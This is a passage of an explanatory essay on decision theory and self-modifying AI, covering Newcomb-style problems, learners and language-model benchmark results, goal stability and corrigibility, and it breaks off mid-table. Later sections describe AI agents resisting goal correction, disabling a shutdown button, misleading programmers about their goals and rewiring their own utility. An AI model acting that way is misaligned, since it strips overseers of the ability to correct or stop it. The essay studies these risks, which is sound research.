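| Agent takes the first box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Leaving the second box behind is certain to cost the agent $1,000 whatever it sees, so the first principle requires taking both. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that always takes both boxes can expect $11,000, while one that always takes only the first can expect $990,000. So before the predictor fills the boxes, any theory that maximizes expected money will recommend a policy of taking only the first box. If the theory also requires taking both boxes once the agent can see them, it recommends that the agent stop following it. If it doesn't, it sometimes requires the agent to give up $1,000 and get nothing in return.

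Garfinkel tentatively keeps the first principle and drops the second. He notes that philosophers usually regard self-effacement as a fairly weak objection to a moral theory, and sees no reason to treat decision theories differently. His critics answer that a general policy of never making things worse itself makes things worse. They add that Son-of-CDT acts like UDT in problems that begin after the rewrite, so it too will sometimes break the first principle. A CDT agent that rewrites itself therefore gives up the feature that made CDT attractive. Garfinkel replies that flaws in the successor don't show that the original criterion is incorrect.

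A third possibility is that no criterion is uniquely correct. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system based on rankings can satisfy every condition on a short list of reasonable ones, and perhaps our demands on decision theories are similarly incompatible. We could then agree that CDT never recommends a certain loss and that UDT is better as a general policy, and there would be nothing further to settle. This would be enough for someone choosing what to build, but not for a philosopher who wants to know which act is rational.

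### Advice that harms the agent who follows it

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) imagines a man whose indiscretion would ruin him if it became public. He can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people respond, though not infallible, and nothing like this will ever happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz considers this insane because the man is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is not one of his options.

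MacAskill's case, *Bomb*, has higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but may contain a bomb that would burn the agent to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent and put the bomb there only if the simulation chose the right-hand box. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases.

| | Predictor expected left | Predictor expected right |
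|---|---|---|
| Agent takes left | No cost | Burns to death |
| Agent takes right | Loses $100 | Loses $100 |

The predictor has left a note saying it expected the agent to take the right-hand box, and the agent can see the bomb in the left-hand box. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction. CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100 to take the right-hand box. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left-hand box, because if the agent's algorithm returned "left", the predictor's simulation would also have returned "left" and there would be no bomb.

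MacAskill says this violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the principle that an agent who is certain of each action's outcome should choose the one with the highest utility. He regards the principle as a basic constraint on any decision theory.

Demski replies that the advice is optimal given the probabilities stated in the problem. Suppose death by fire is as bad for the agent as losing *D* dollars. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the right-hand box costs $100 for certain, and a policy of taking the left-hand box has an expected cost of *D* ÷ 10²⁴ dollars. The left-hand policy is better unless *D* is more than 10²⁶. A CDT agent that could rewrite itself before the simulation ran would make the same calculation and choose to become an agent that takes the left-hand box.

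Demski compares an agent who complains about seeing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet with trillion-trillion-to-one odds in his favour, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. More generally, he thinks anyone who states a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it and judge them on how well they deal with that whole process.

MacAskill objects that prior beliefs are a strange standard. Suppose you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but have since found that you prefer hummus. He says you should still choose avocado if you go by your prior. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what you have learned, and "choose whichever I turn out to like" is better by your prior than "always choose avocado". This answers the sandwich example, where UDT and ordinary updating lead to the same choice, but it doesn't make Bomb less uncomfortable, because there they lead to different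 choices.

FDT's recommendation also depends on what the simulated agent saw, a detail that MacAskill left open and one commenter asked about. If it saw no bomb, the best policy is to take the left-hand box when it is safe and pay $100 when it isn't, so an agent who sees the bomb should pay. In the difficult version, the prediction is about what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) specifies this version.

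Following Guaranteed Payoffs can also leave you worse off. Suppose a reliable predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, paying $2 if you win and charging $1 if you lose. It pays winners only if it predicts that they would have paid after losing. If you would pay, the bet is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If you follow Guaranteed Payoffs and nothing else depends on your choice, you will refuse to pay after losing, so the predictor won't pay you if you win, and the bet is worth nothing.

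Soares accepts the uncomfortable advice in his own case. He says that if he faced two full transparent boxes, he would take only one and leave the $1,000, because he wants to be the kind of agent who sees two full boxes. In Bomb, however, the agent is in the rare situation where such a policy fails, and it dies by following the policy.

The two sides can agree on the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether an agent that knows which situation it is in should give any weight to situations it knows it is not in. Schwarz says neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgement from neutral premises.

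Schwarz also describes a CDT agent that resists blackmail because it is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission. Similarly, a CDT agent that cares about its copy's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate with the copy. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. Such preferences could remove many of the agent's reasons to rewrite itself, but only by changing what it wants. Concern for others fits well with Friendliness, but a desire for revenge could be dangerous.

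### Which problems are fair?

Claims that FDT or UDT is stable assume that the agent faces fair problems, in which its payoff depends on what it does or would do. Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it refers to evidence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it refers to what would happen if the agent acted differently, a defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz grants that on one reading FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

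Soares agrees that some problems are unfair, such as one in which a predictor gives $1,000,000 to anyone who uses FDT. These problems can't help us choose between theories, because for each one, someone could describe another that rewards CDT. But Newcomb's predictor responds to what agents choose, and a decision theory is meant to tell them what to choose. If it is unfair to criticise CDT for choosing badly in Newcomb's problem, he argues, any agent could excuse any mistake by saying that its decision theory made it choose that way.

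This is a good answer to the complaint that the predictor punishes rational people, but it doesn't settle Schwarz's question about what the agent controls. The tiling theorems avoid some of the vagueness by using an exact condition, Policy Fairness, though that condition could still favour one side of the debate.

MacAskill tests the idea of fairness with a predictor whose predictions are based only on whether someone is Scottish or English. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two, so the predictor fills the box for Scots. As in Newcomb's problem, people who take one box tend to be richer. But the predictor isn't running anyone's algorithm, so on the most natural interpretation, FDT treats the link between choice and prediction as only a correlation and recommends taking two boxes. MacAskill thinks most realistic predictors are like this, and that FDT therefore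 recommends two boxes in most versions of the problem that motivated it.

A defender can accept two-boxing here, as Demski suggested. The payoff depends on the agent's nationality, so the problem isn't fair in the relevant sense, and rewriting the agent's code wouldn't change the prediction. MacAskill answers that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. He adds that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. If we gradually turned a simple physical process into a predictor, FDT would at some point switch from taking two boxes to taking one because of a tiny physical change.

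*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) replies that one-boxing follows once we assume that the agent and the predictor are computing the same function. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems are doing so. He imagines two calculators that differ only in that the second shows a minus sign when the first doesn't, and doesn't show one when the first does. They compute different functions if the sign means the same thing on both, but the same function if its meaning is reversed on the second. We can't tell which description is right from the physical facts alone. Demski regards this as a problem for other theories too, since EDT can run into trouble when an agent that is itself a program proves too much about its own actions.

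In another of Schwarz's cases, *Procreation*, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children, and followers of FDT have much worse lives than followers of CDT. One reader objected that the story is inconsistent if every father in the family reasoned identically, because none of them had a reason to start the line. Schwarz replied that the father only needs to have been *likely* to choose the same way.

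This man might also not want to change his decision theory. If his father could have rewritten himself too, FDT would treat the son's choice to rewrite himself as determining what his father did, and would recommend against rewriting for the same reason. The son's decision theory would then be stable, but he would still be miserable.

The purpose of a decision theory determines how much the restriction to fair problems matters. Barnett notes that someone choosing a theory to program into an AI may ignore problems the AI will never face, but someone seeking a theory of ideal rationality cannot. A designer could therefore accept UDT despite Procreation if the AI will never face anything like it. But the designer would have to take unfair problems seriously if they were common.

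### Stability is cheap

A paperclip maximiser's goals are perfectly stable, though defenders of stability can reply that a decision theory isn't supposed to judge goals. But some decision procedures, such as Alphabetical Decision Theory, are also stable without being good. An agent that uses UDT with a foolish prior may likewise keep following a foolish policy.

Stability can therefore serve as a filter, as Demski uses it, but not as a way to choose among the theories that pass. It counts against CDT and EDT, but not against Son-of-CDT or UDT. Soares concedes that CDT is internally consistent in that no argument could make a true CDT agent want to use anything else in problems that began in its past.

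He appeals instead to people who haven't yet settled on a theory. They will probably find it absurd that a CDT agent pays in Retro Blackmail, where it could have installed a patch and kept its $100 million. He thinks such cases can persuade humans because they are not genuine CDT agents and can give up the theory if it conflicts with more basic judgements about which actions are good.

MacAskill makes the same kind of appeal with Bomb, a closely related case. An agent that refuses the blackmailer does well because the researcher predicts the refusal. If the researcher made a mistake and released the virus anyway, refusing would cost the agent $150 million instead of $100 million. An agent that takes the left-hand box also does well unless the predictor makes a mistake, in which case the agent dies. Anyone who admires the first policy and rejects the second needs to explain the difference.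 The size of the loss isn't enough to explain it, since the chance of a mistake in Bomb is so small. One possible difference is that refusing to pay defeats someone who is trying to exploit the agent, while the predictor in Bomb wants nothing from the agent, but that has no weight of its own in FDT or UDT.

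## What do trained AI systems converge on?

Training has not led AI systems to any single decision theory so far. Simple learners that rate each action by its past rewards learn to make CDT's choice in some Newcomblike problems and EDT's in others, and some never settle. Newer language models mostly reject CDT when asked about thought experiments, but they play very differently from one another in games.

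The arguments so far concern an agent with an explicit decision theory that it can inspect and replace. Developers instead build today's leading systems by adjusting their behaviour until they score well, so if such a system has a decision theory at all, that theory is a pattern in what the system has learned.

### Policies that survive learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and changes its behaviour to get more reward. A *value-based* learner estimates the reward it can expect from each action in each situation, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out what such a learner can converge to.

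An agent's policy is the probability that it takes each action in each situation. Rewards in an ordinary environment depend only on the situation and the action, but in a Newcomblike environment they can also depend directly on the policy. Bell and colleagues give the example of a trial in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which to expect, so the trial may favour careful driving. But if every such car drives carefully and other drivers know it, they start cutting in, and journeys take longer than the trial suggested.

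A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it might take has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates of expected reward become accurate if its policy converges, and that the learner eventually almost always takes an action with the highest estimate. If the learner settled on a policy under which some other action did better, its estimates would eventually reflect this and the learner would move away from that policy.

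Their version of Newcomb's problem uses small rewards. The open box is worth 5, and the closed box is worth 10 or nothing. The agent takes only the closed box with probability *p*. The predictor knows *p* but can't foresee how the agent's random choice will turn out, so it fills the closed box with probability *p*. The expected rewards are:

- one box: 10*p*
- two boxes: 10*p* + 5

Taking two boxes is better by 5 whatever *p* is, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take two. The average reward under a policy is

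*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box. A learner that starts at *p* = 0.5 gets an average of 5 from one box and 10 from two, so it takes two more often. The predictor then fills the closed box less often and both averages fall, but two boxes stay ahead. If the learner converges, it ends with a reward of 5, the worst average any policy gives.

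This is CDT's choice, although nobody programmed the learner to use CDT. The result depends on how the predictor works. If it forecast each actual choice with 99% accuracy, like the predictor described earlier, and the learner couldn't randomise unpredictably, the learner would earn far more on average from one box and learn to take it. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because someone with the source code may know a program's probabilities without knowing its next choice.

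If the agent stops exploring, it can get stuck taking one box because it never finds out what taking two would bring. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. These learners usually converge to the policy with the highest expected reward among those they consider, which here means taking one box.

Some environments have several ratifiable policies. Suppose a learner and another player each choose *a* or *b*, and the other player draws its choice from the learner's policy. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 if their choices differ. Always choosing *a* is ratifiable, but so is always choosing *b*, because a learner that tries *a* once against a player choosing *b* gets 0 instead of 1. Two identical learners could therefore settle on different policies if their early experience differed.

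### When learning never settles

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the environment's response. A learner still might not reach one, just as a self-modifying agent might not reach a fixed point.

One example is the appointment with Death, in which an agent chooses between Aleppo and Damascus. It gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. If the agent usually goes to Aleppo, Damascus is safer, and vice versa. Choosing each city with probability 1/2 is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. But one common type of learner nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated reward and only occasionally explores, so it can never choose the cities with equal probability and can't converge.

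*Softmax* learners do better. They give every action some chance, favor actions with higher estimated value, and slowly become less random. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Softmax learners reliably found this policy in simulations if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

Even slow learning sometimes fails to converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often. Near that policy, each update tends to push a softmax learner further away, and they proved that the learner almost surely never converges. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays each move as often as the learner does, with the learner scoring 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. Learners that explored only occasionally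 kept switching their favourite move, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues suspect that even the overall share of each move never settles, but they have not proved it.

The theorem covers only value-based learners. Developers usually train language models with methods that adjust the policy directly, and Bell and colleagues left those for later work.

### What language models answer

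The main test of language models on these problems is the Decision Theory Benchmark, or DTBench, which grew out of a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and others released in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. 407 of them test capability and have correct answers, such as questions about what CDT would recommend in a given case. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model itself would take one box, and have no correct answers.

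*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability questions right. Random guessing would get 40%. The scores of 2024 models are now out of date. But a model can know exactly what each decision theory recommends without using any of them to make its own choices.

The 2024 work also found that models with higher capability scores gave more answers favouring EDT, and newer models show the same pattern. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which confirmed this pattern. In the benchmark team's 2026 results, the correlation between capability and rejecting CDT was about 0.8 across all models, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

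General capability still predicted a model's attitude after the team controlled for how well the model understood the particular scenario. More capable models might be better at working out which answer fits a preference that all models share, but understanding the scenario better doesn't fully explain the trend.

We can't yet conclude that intelligence leads to EDT. Among Anthropic's flagship models, rejecting CDT correlates as closely with release date as with capability, so anything else that changed between models could be responsible. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test that found the models unanimous, suggests training data as one explanation, since people who write about decision theory online may favour one-boxing. Models from different companies could then agree because they learned from much of the same text. They would have converged through shared evidence,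 as Bayesian observers do, rather than through self-modification.

The label "EDT" may also be misleading, because few of the benchmark's questions separate EDT from FDT or UDT. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol directly which theory is correct, each chose FDT in all 100 attempts. Some attitude questions also measure other things. In one, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will train an agent to behave more like CDT than EDT, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn the user. Claude Opus 4.7 said no every time, which counts as a CDT answer but could simply reflect a view about an assistant's duties.

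A model's choice can also depend on how the problem is worded. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, the blogger jacktlab found that the models agreed on one-boxing. But in another informal test, Claude Fable 5 took two boxes under the standard wording and one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think. An agent with a settled decision theory would not change its choice because of that instruction.

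### What language models do with similar players

Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour more directly by having nine language models play the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten choices at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Six of the models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and switched to always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, even when told the other player was 100% similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every score.

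Some models explained their choices by treating the similarity score, *s*, as the probability that the other player would make the same move. They also had to assume what the other player would do otherwise, and most often they assumed it would defect. With the payoffs used earlier for the game against a copy, cooperating is then worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better when *s* is above 50%. A few models assumed instead that the other player would otherwise do the opposite of their own move. Defecting is then worth *s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − 2*s*, so cooperation is better only when *s* is above 75%. Two models that both reason as EDT does could therefore choose differently when *s* is between 50% and 75%.

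The models' written reasoning mostly appealed to their own payoff rather than the total for both players, so they were probably not cooperating out of generosity. But they also responded to things other than real correlations. Some cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. Describing the same measure as a difference instead of a similarity made some models cooperate less. Several of the nine models were the smaller ones in their makers' ranges, so the most capable systems may behave differently.

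### Training a model towards CDT

Further training can also move a language model against the general trend. In 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. The payoffs were the earlier ones minus 1, so mutual cooperation earned 1, mutual defection 0, a lone defector 2 and a lone cooperator −1. The researchers generated 16 attempts at a time, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

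Suppose 12 of the attempts cooperate and 4 defect:

- each cooperator scores (11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.47
- each defector scores (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) ÷ 15 = 1.6

The group's average is 0.75, so training makes defection more likely. This happens in any mixed group, even though a group scores 1 if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone defects. Training fails in the same way on Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem. It credits each attempt for doing better than the others, but takes no account of how the model's general tendency determines what its copies do.

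After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from favouring only EDT to favouring only CDT, and 2 moved the other way. So training on a game changed what the model said about decision theory in general. The researchers designed the training to produce this effect cheaply, and they doubt that companies will train models on such games directly. Ordinary training with several agents might push models in the same direction more weakly, and developers might be able to reverse the effect.

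### Systems that rewrite their own code

Sakana AI's Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) comes closer to the self-modifying agents of the theory, but it changes the program around a language model rather than the model itself. The program gives the model tools and instructions, and together they form a coding agent. The agent proposes a change to the program and writes the new code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. Versions that still work and can still edit code join an archive. The system picks the parents of later versions from this archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.

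Unlike a rewrite of the original Gödel machine, a new version of the agent needs no proof that it is an improvement, and it can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. The best agent's score on a standard set of software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The useful changes included better tools for editing files and a step that generates several solutions and picks one. That step changes how the agent chooses between pieces of code, but not how it treats predictions or copies of itself. The language model stayed the same, as did the outer process that selected parents and ran the tests.

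No experiment appears to have let an AI system replace its own decision theory in a setting where doing so would improve its performance. The Darwin Gödel Machine's programming tasks offered no such benefit, since whether a system takes one box or two in Newcomb's problem has no effect on whether its programs work.

If the tests did include Newcomb's problem, the result would depend on which code the predictor examined. If it examined each new version, then with Bell and colleagues' rewards, a version that always took one box would score 10 and a version that always took two would score 5, so selection would favour one-boxing. If it examined only the original program, the closed box would have the same contents for every later version, and versions that took both boxes would score 5 more than those that took one. Selection by tests would then produce the behaviour of Son-of-CDT, even though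 no agent had reasoned its way to it.

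## Does stability protect good goals or lock in bad ones?

Stability can do either, because an AI's reasons for keeping its goals don't depend on whether the goals are good. An AI that foresees the effects of rewriting itself and judges them by its present goals will normally keep those goals. This protects people if the designers got the goals right. If they made a mistake, the AI has the same reasons to keep the wrong goals and to stop anyone from correcting them.

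### Why an agent would keep its goals

Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people because he judges it by the values he already has, and *Preference stability* applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximiser. The ability to rewrite its goals therefore doesn't give an AI a motive to do so.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes an agent that loves books. If a random mutation or an arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning books, it would then work against what it now wants. He expects such an agent to write out its goals explicitly and protect them, because later versions will also want to rewrite themselves and will need to know which goals the changes should serve.

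Omohundro is much less confident that designers can stop an AI from modifying itself. If they deny it access to its own machine code, or make it feel revulsion at editing itself, it can build a separate program to do the forbidden calculations or add a new layer of software that it is free to edit. On this view, only the AI's own wish to keep its goals can preserve them.

Omohundro allows for exceptions, which arise because an AI has to store its utility function somewhere in the physical world. An AI might delete parts of a very large utility function to save memory if it never expected to need them. It might have a strange goal that refers to its own utility function, such as wanting the stored function to have the value zero. Or it might add a desire for revenge and show the new code to its rivals to deter them from attacking, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. *Rational agents have universal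 drives* (2013) adds cases of hardship. A very poor system might accept money to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep part of its old ones to avoid destruction.

A CDT agent may need to acquire a desire for revenge to make its threats credible, while a UDT agent can retaliate without one. A Friendly AI that used UDT would therefore have one less reason to change its goals. Its retaliation might still hurt people, but it would have used its original goals to decide whether a policy of retaliating was worth that risk.

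### Foreseeing the change

Omohundro's argument assumes that an AI predicts how it would behave after a rewrite and judges that behaviour by its current goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a mathematical model to examine what happens without these assumptions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will use at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, which the agent multiplies by a discount factor γ, less than 1, for each step of delay.

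The model compares three kinds of agent:

- **Hedonistic** agents judge each future moment by the utility function they will have at that moment.
- **Ignorant** agents judge the future by their current utility function, but predict it as if a rewrite would not affect their later choices.
- **Realistic** agents judge the future by their current utility function and correctly predict that a rewrite would change their later choices.

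Everitt and colleagues imagine an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility function to 1, whatever happens. To see how the agents differ, suppose that γ is 0.9, so a steady utility of *x* per step is worth *x* ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10*x* in total. Suppose also that the AI averages 0.6 per step when it tries to win and 0.1 when it doesn't care. From the next step on, the two options are worth:

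| Kind of agent | Keep the chess goal | Set utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because its later self will be perfectly satisfied. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to keep playing well. Only the realistic agent recognizes that it would stop trying to win and would therefore play worse.

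Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. It is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to adopt a utility function that everything satisfies. The agent might then not care about being turned off, or it might care only about surviving to enjoy its utility, which would make it hard to stop. An ignorant agent may damage its own code by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose equally well by its original utility function in all the situations it actually reaches.

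Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates its consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. The theorem about realistic agents proves the "if" half. The "only if" half depends on showing how the two other kinds of agent go wrong, so it is less general than it sounds. It is still a useful warning, because they think ordinary reinforcement learning could give an agent the same incentives as a hedonistic one.

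The theorem holds only if the agent knows exactly which of its actions will modify it, and how. It covers changes to the agent's own utility function, but the agent could still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. The model also assumes that what the agent observes next doesn't depend on how it has rewritten itself. This excludes predictors who read the new code, even though such situations give a CDT agent its main reason to rewrite itself. It also excludes rivals who back down when they find a desire for revenge in the code.

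### Small errors that grow

A realistic agent in this model always finds the best action, which no real machine could do. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens if the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best. They call an agent an *ε-optimiser* at a given moment if its choice is worth at most ε less than the best available one, where a choice's worth is the discounted sum of all later utility.

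Suppose an agent is an ε-optimiser at the first step and can rewrite itself however it likes. Compared with going back to its original policy at step *t*, its expected loss from that step on is at most

min(ε ÷ γ^(t−1), 1 ÷ (1 − γ)).

The first term grows exponentially with *t* because a loss of δ at step *t* is discounted to γ^(t−1) × δ when measured from the first step. An agent that tolerates a discounted loss of ε can therefore lose much more than ε at a later step. The second term is the most utility that any agent could lose.

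Suppose γ is again 0.9 and ε is 0.01. The agent could turn itself into a program that acts perfectly for 66 steps and then does nothing useful. From step 67 on, it would lose all 10 units of the utility still available. Judged from the first step, that loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, slightly less than 0.01, so it is within the agent's tolerance. With γ at 0.99, the program could act perfectly for 917 steps before doing the same thing. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself, and was an ε-optimiser at every step, would still have to come within 0.01 of the best choice at step 67. An agent that can rewrite itself may by then have discarded the procedure that kept its errors small.

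Mistaken knowledge has a different effect. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too steep a discount rate. If the utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, the agent never loses more than 2ε ÷ (1 − γ), which is 0.2 out of 10 with the same figures. For an error of 0.01 in the agent's probabilities, the limit is about 1.65. Neither limit rises with time, because the agent accepts only rewrites that are at least as good as staying the same, judged by its nearly correct knowledge. The seed AI whose programmer typed 3% instead of 0.3% has this kind of flaw. Its discount rate may greatly reduce the utility it achieves, but rewriting won't make the rate any worse.

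This is reassuring only if the error in the goals is small everywhere. If the utility function can be wrong by 0.5 per step, the limit on the loss is 10, which is all the utility available. Stability also preserves bad goals, such as a paperclip maximiser's, when a system rewrites itself.

Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case, not what they expect most agents to do. Their agents can change themselves in any way at any time, and nobody can correct them. The exponential loss wouldn't matter to designers who cared as little about the distant future as the agent does. But designers may discount the future only to make planning manageable, in which case they would care very much about what happens at step 67.

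### Steering goals towards a resting point

Some designers might let an AI's goals change a little if they could limit the change. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) agrees with Omohundro that a highly capable AI would find ways around any part of its code that designers tried to make unchangeable. He suggests giving the AI a *metagoal*, a goal about how its other goals may change.

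Let G(t) be the AI's goals at time *t*, let d measure how different two sets of goals are, and let N be a fixed interval. The simplest metagoal is to ensure that

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N)), where c is less than 1.

In other words, each change in the goals must be at most c times the size of the previous one, where c is a fixed number below 1. If c is 0.5 and the first change has size 1, the later ones are at most 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and the goals never move more than 2 in total. If c is 0.9, they could move almost 10. The goals settle down, but possibly far from where the designers set them.

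Goertzel bases his argument on the contraction mapping theorem. The theorem applies to a function that brings every pair of points closer together by at least a fixed factor, in a space without gaps. Such a function has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly leads there from any starting point. For example, pressing a calculator's cosine key repeatedly leads to the same number whatever number you start with. Goertzel applies the theorem to a probability distribution over all the states the AI might be in, including its goals. A function, F, takes the distribution for one period to the distribution for the next.

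He argues that the metagoal makes F a contraction on average, so the AI should approach a statistical equilibrium. Its goals would still fluctuate slightly, because the environment keeps disturbing them while the metagoal keeps damping the changes.

This argument has a gap. The metagoal compares an AI's goals with the same AI's earlier goals, but the theorem requires F to bring different systems closer together. A Friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser could each halve the change in their goals every interval and still settle on completely different goals. If F were a contraction, both would reach the same equilibrium regardless of what their designers wanted, which would not protect good goals.

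Goertzel only sketches a proof, and he lists multiple equilibria among the ways it could fail. The AI might also put too little effort into the metagoal, gradually work around it, or suffer a rare shock large enough to outweigh all the small improvements. The measure d might miss what matters. For example, "protect all people" and "protect no people" would score as very similar on a measure that compared only wording.

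He also describes versions in which the metagoal and the measure can change too, as long as they change less and less. In another variant, *moderated goal evolution*, the goals never have to settle but may change only at a modest pace. One design for this uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point under weaker conditions but doesn't give a general method for finding it. Slow change would give people time to notice that an AI's goals were going wrong, but they would still need to be able to intervene.

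### Correcting an AI that wants to stay as it is

An AI with the wrong goals has a reason to prevent correction even if it understands the mistake. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximises a utility function U and learns that its programmers meant it to maximise U*. Changing to U* would result in a lower value of U, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change, perhaps by persuading the programmers that it already maximises U*.

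Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their realistic agents. They also point out that an AI whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns about human values would have an incentive to stop itself from learning, which would make its first guess about those values permanent.

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists many kinds of outside correction. At a minimum, it must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. When it rewrites itself, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, and any successors it builds must be corrigible too.

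Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalised for deceiving people or blocking its off switch still has a reason to mislead its programmers, so it will search for methods that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil. They want an agent that has no incentive to resist its programmers.

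"Corrigibility" studies a simplified case with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, describes the agent's normal task, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down safely. The difficulty is combining the two.

Suppose the normal task is worth 100, shutting down is worth 0, and there is a 10% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can expect 90. If it could disable the button and lose only 5 by doing so, it would expect 95, so it would disable the button. If shutting down were worth 200, the agent would do better if someone pressed the button, and it might do something alarming to make sure of that.

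### Why indifference fails

*Utility indifference*, a method from Stuart Armstrong, tries to remove both incentives by making the agent expect the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the AI should also want to keep the switch working even when it can modify itself. Soares and colleagues define a version of the method as follows, where a₁ is the agent's first action:

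- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N.
- If someone presses it, U = U_S + f(a₁).
- f(a₁) = E(U_N | not pressed; a₁) − E(U_S | pressed; a₁)

The correction, f, adds the utility the agent would have expected without the press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. After a press, f is already fixed, so the agent does best by shutting down as U_S requires. Before the press, both branches have the same expected value, E(U_N | not pressed; a₁), so the agent won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press.

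The method fails when the agent builds something that should also obey the button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machinery stop on command costs 1 unit of U_N, and that leaving it running after a shutdown would be a disaster worth −1,000 by U_S:

| | U_N if not pressed | U_S if pressed | Correction f | U if pressed |
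|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery obeys the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
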